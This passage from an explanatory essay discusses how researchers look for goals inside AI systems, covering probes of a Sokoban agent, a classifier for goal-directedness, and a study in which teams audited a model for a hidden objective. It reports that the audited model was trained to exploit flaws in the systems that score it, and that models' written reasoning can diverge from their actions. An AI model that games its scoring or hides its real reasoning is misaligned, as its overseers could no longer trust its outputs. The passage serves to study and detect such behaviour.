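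The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Sometimes the agent seemed to start on one route, find it blocked, and switch to another. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate as it kept computing.

To test whether these plans guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added two patterns from the probes to the agent's activity. They added the pattern for "never" at the squares of the short route, and the other pattern represented a step or push in the direction of the long route. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

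| Change made in the agent's last layer | Success with patterns from the trained probes | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent would walk | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Where it would push a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the first layer, attempts to change where the agent would push a box succeeded only 56.2 per cent of the time, and the results for random patterns varied a good deal. The evidence is still much stronger than Arghal and colleagues', because changing the decoded plan reliably changed the behaviour in the predicted way.

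However, these experiments changed the agent's plan but not its goal. The agent still put every box on a target, but by a worse route. In behavioural terms, the researchers disturbed the agent from the inside and it reached the same outcome another way, though partly through their guidance. They did not look for a separate state that represents having all the boxes on targets. A defender of the representational account would want to find such a state, change it, and see the agent pursue a different arrangement of boxes with equal skill.

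### Can a classifier recognise goals?

In each of these studies, the researchers needed to know something about the network's behaviour before they could interpret its activity. The correct answers for the Sokoban probes came from what the agent did next. Mini and colleagues knew that the maze network often went to the cheese, so they looked for channels that tracked it. Perhaps researchers could avoid choosing a particular goal by training a classifier on many systems to distinguish those with goals from those without.

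Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried this. They begin with two ways of generating a policy. The first is to choose all its actions at random. The second is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly the best for it. They define the goal-directedness of a policy *π* as how much more likely it is to come from the second procedure than from the first:

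*G*(*π*) = P(*π* | random reward) / P(*π* | random actions).

For example, if a policy comes up three times in a thousand with random rewards and once in a thousand with random actions, *G* is 3. These probabilities are usually impossible to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two procedures. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from a reward function, *G* is *p*/(1 − *p*). In the example, an ideal classifier would give 3/4, so *G* would be 3/4 divided by 1/4, which is 3.

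They also consider "sparse" reward functions, which reward only a few situations. They expect the resulting policies to be more far-sighted, since an agent may have to take many unrewarded steps to reach a reward.

Xu and Rivera applied the idea to the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on mathematics problems in the usual way, scoring the model's prediction of every token (a word or piece of a word). They trained other copies by scoring only one random token in each text, which they treated as similar to a sparse reward. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. It placed models trained by scoring ten random tokens between the other two.

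This shows that how a model is trained leaves a detectable trace in its activity, but the trace may not be goal-directedness, since there is little reason to think that scoring fewer tokens makes a model pursue anything more persistently. Xu and Rivera accept that they have no settled standard to check their classifiers against.

Their method failed one of their own tests. They took policies for a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, and changed 70 to 80 of each policy's 500 choices so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals, although checking whether the passenger arrived would have revealed the difference.

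Rajcic and Søgaard object that this approach trains a classifier on common examples of goal-directed systems in the hope that it will generalise. Without exact criteria for having a goal, nobody can properly check whether it has generalised. The classifier therefore reflects whatever its makers assumed when they labelled the examples. If they assume that sparse training produces goals, it will classify a system as having goals whenever it detects sparse training.

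Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a system must contain a complete record of its goal. A mouse might learn to search for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. A researcher who examined its brain would find a state that stands for yellow things. We could call cheese the goal because of the surroundings in which the mouse learned, or we could put out yellow soap and conclude from its behaviour that it was after anything yellow. We could not decide which description to use by examining its brain alone.

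Research on mice has found brain cells that track progress through a task without encoding a particular goal. If this kind of coding is common, a search for a brain state that represents the outcome could fail even in an animal that does pursue that outcome.

So internal evidence can't identify a goal without some idea of which behaviour would count as pursuing it. Researchers don't need the full behavioural account for this. Bush and colleagues used a definition of planning, and a defender of the representational account could use a theory of how desires guide action. With such a criterion, researchers can look inside a system to learn what it would do in untested situations, which its behaviour in a few trials may not show.

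### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can discover a model's hidden goal. They first taught a language model about supposed flaws in the automatic systems that score models' answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, so "do whatever the scoring system rates highly" described its behaviour better than a list of separate habits.

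Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was, and three of them found it. Their methods included searching the training data, using prompts designed to expose the model's behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into many patterns that people can try to interpret. The team that failed could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data.

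The experiment is good evidence that access to more than a model's answers helps investigators find a hidden goal. It is weaker evidence for internal methods in particular, because the successful teams also had the training data. The experimenters could mark the teams' answers only because they had created the objective and confirmed, by testing behaviour, that the model pursued it. For an ordinary model, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so investigators who find a suspicious pattern have to check whether the pattern predicts what the model does.

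### What a model writes before it acts

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easier to read than the network's activity, and it sometimes contains an explicitly stated goal.

A model's written reasoning can affect what it does. Arghal and colleagues found that by the time GPT-OSS-20B had finished reasoning, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, so it had in effect made the choice while writing. The reasoning can also help to explain failure. When the researchers hid parts of the grid until the model came near them, the model walked into walls and retraced its path. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next move and rarely mentioned earlier ones. A more capable model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also backtracked needlessly and reasoned in the same way. This suggests that the models failed because they did not keep track of where they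 had been, rather than because they were not pursuing the goal.

But what a model writes may not match what it does, as with the model that planned several measurements of each block and took only one. A model may also leave out something that influences it, so reasoning that doesn't mention a goal is only weak evidence that the model lacks that goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that people who read such reasoning have to judge it subjectively, and that we may learn little about ordinary use from the artificial situations in these studies.

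We can test reasoning text in much the same way as internal activity. If a model writes that it wants the lowest price, a researcher can delete that sentence, or change "lowest" to "highest", and let the model continue. If the model then bargains differently, the sentence was helping to guide its behaviour. If it bargains as before, the stated aim may be unused, like the cheese's position in the network of the mouse that always goes right. The researcher can also change the seller's offers and see whether the model adjusts its bargaining to get the lowest price.
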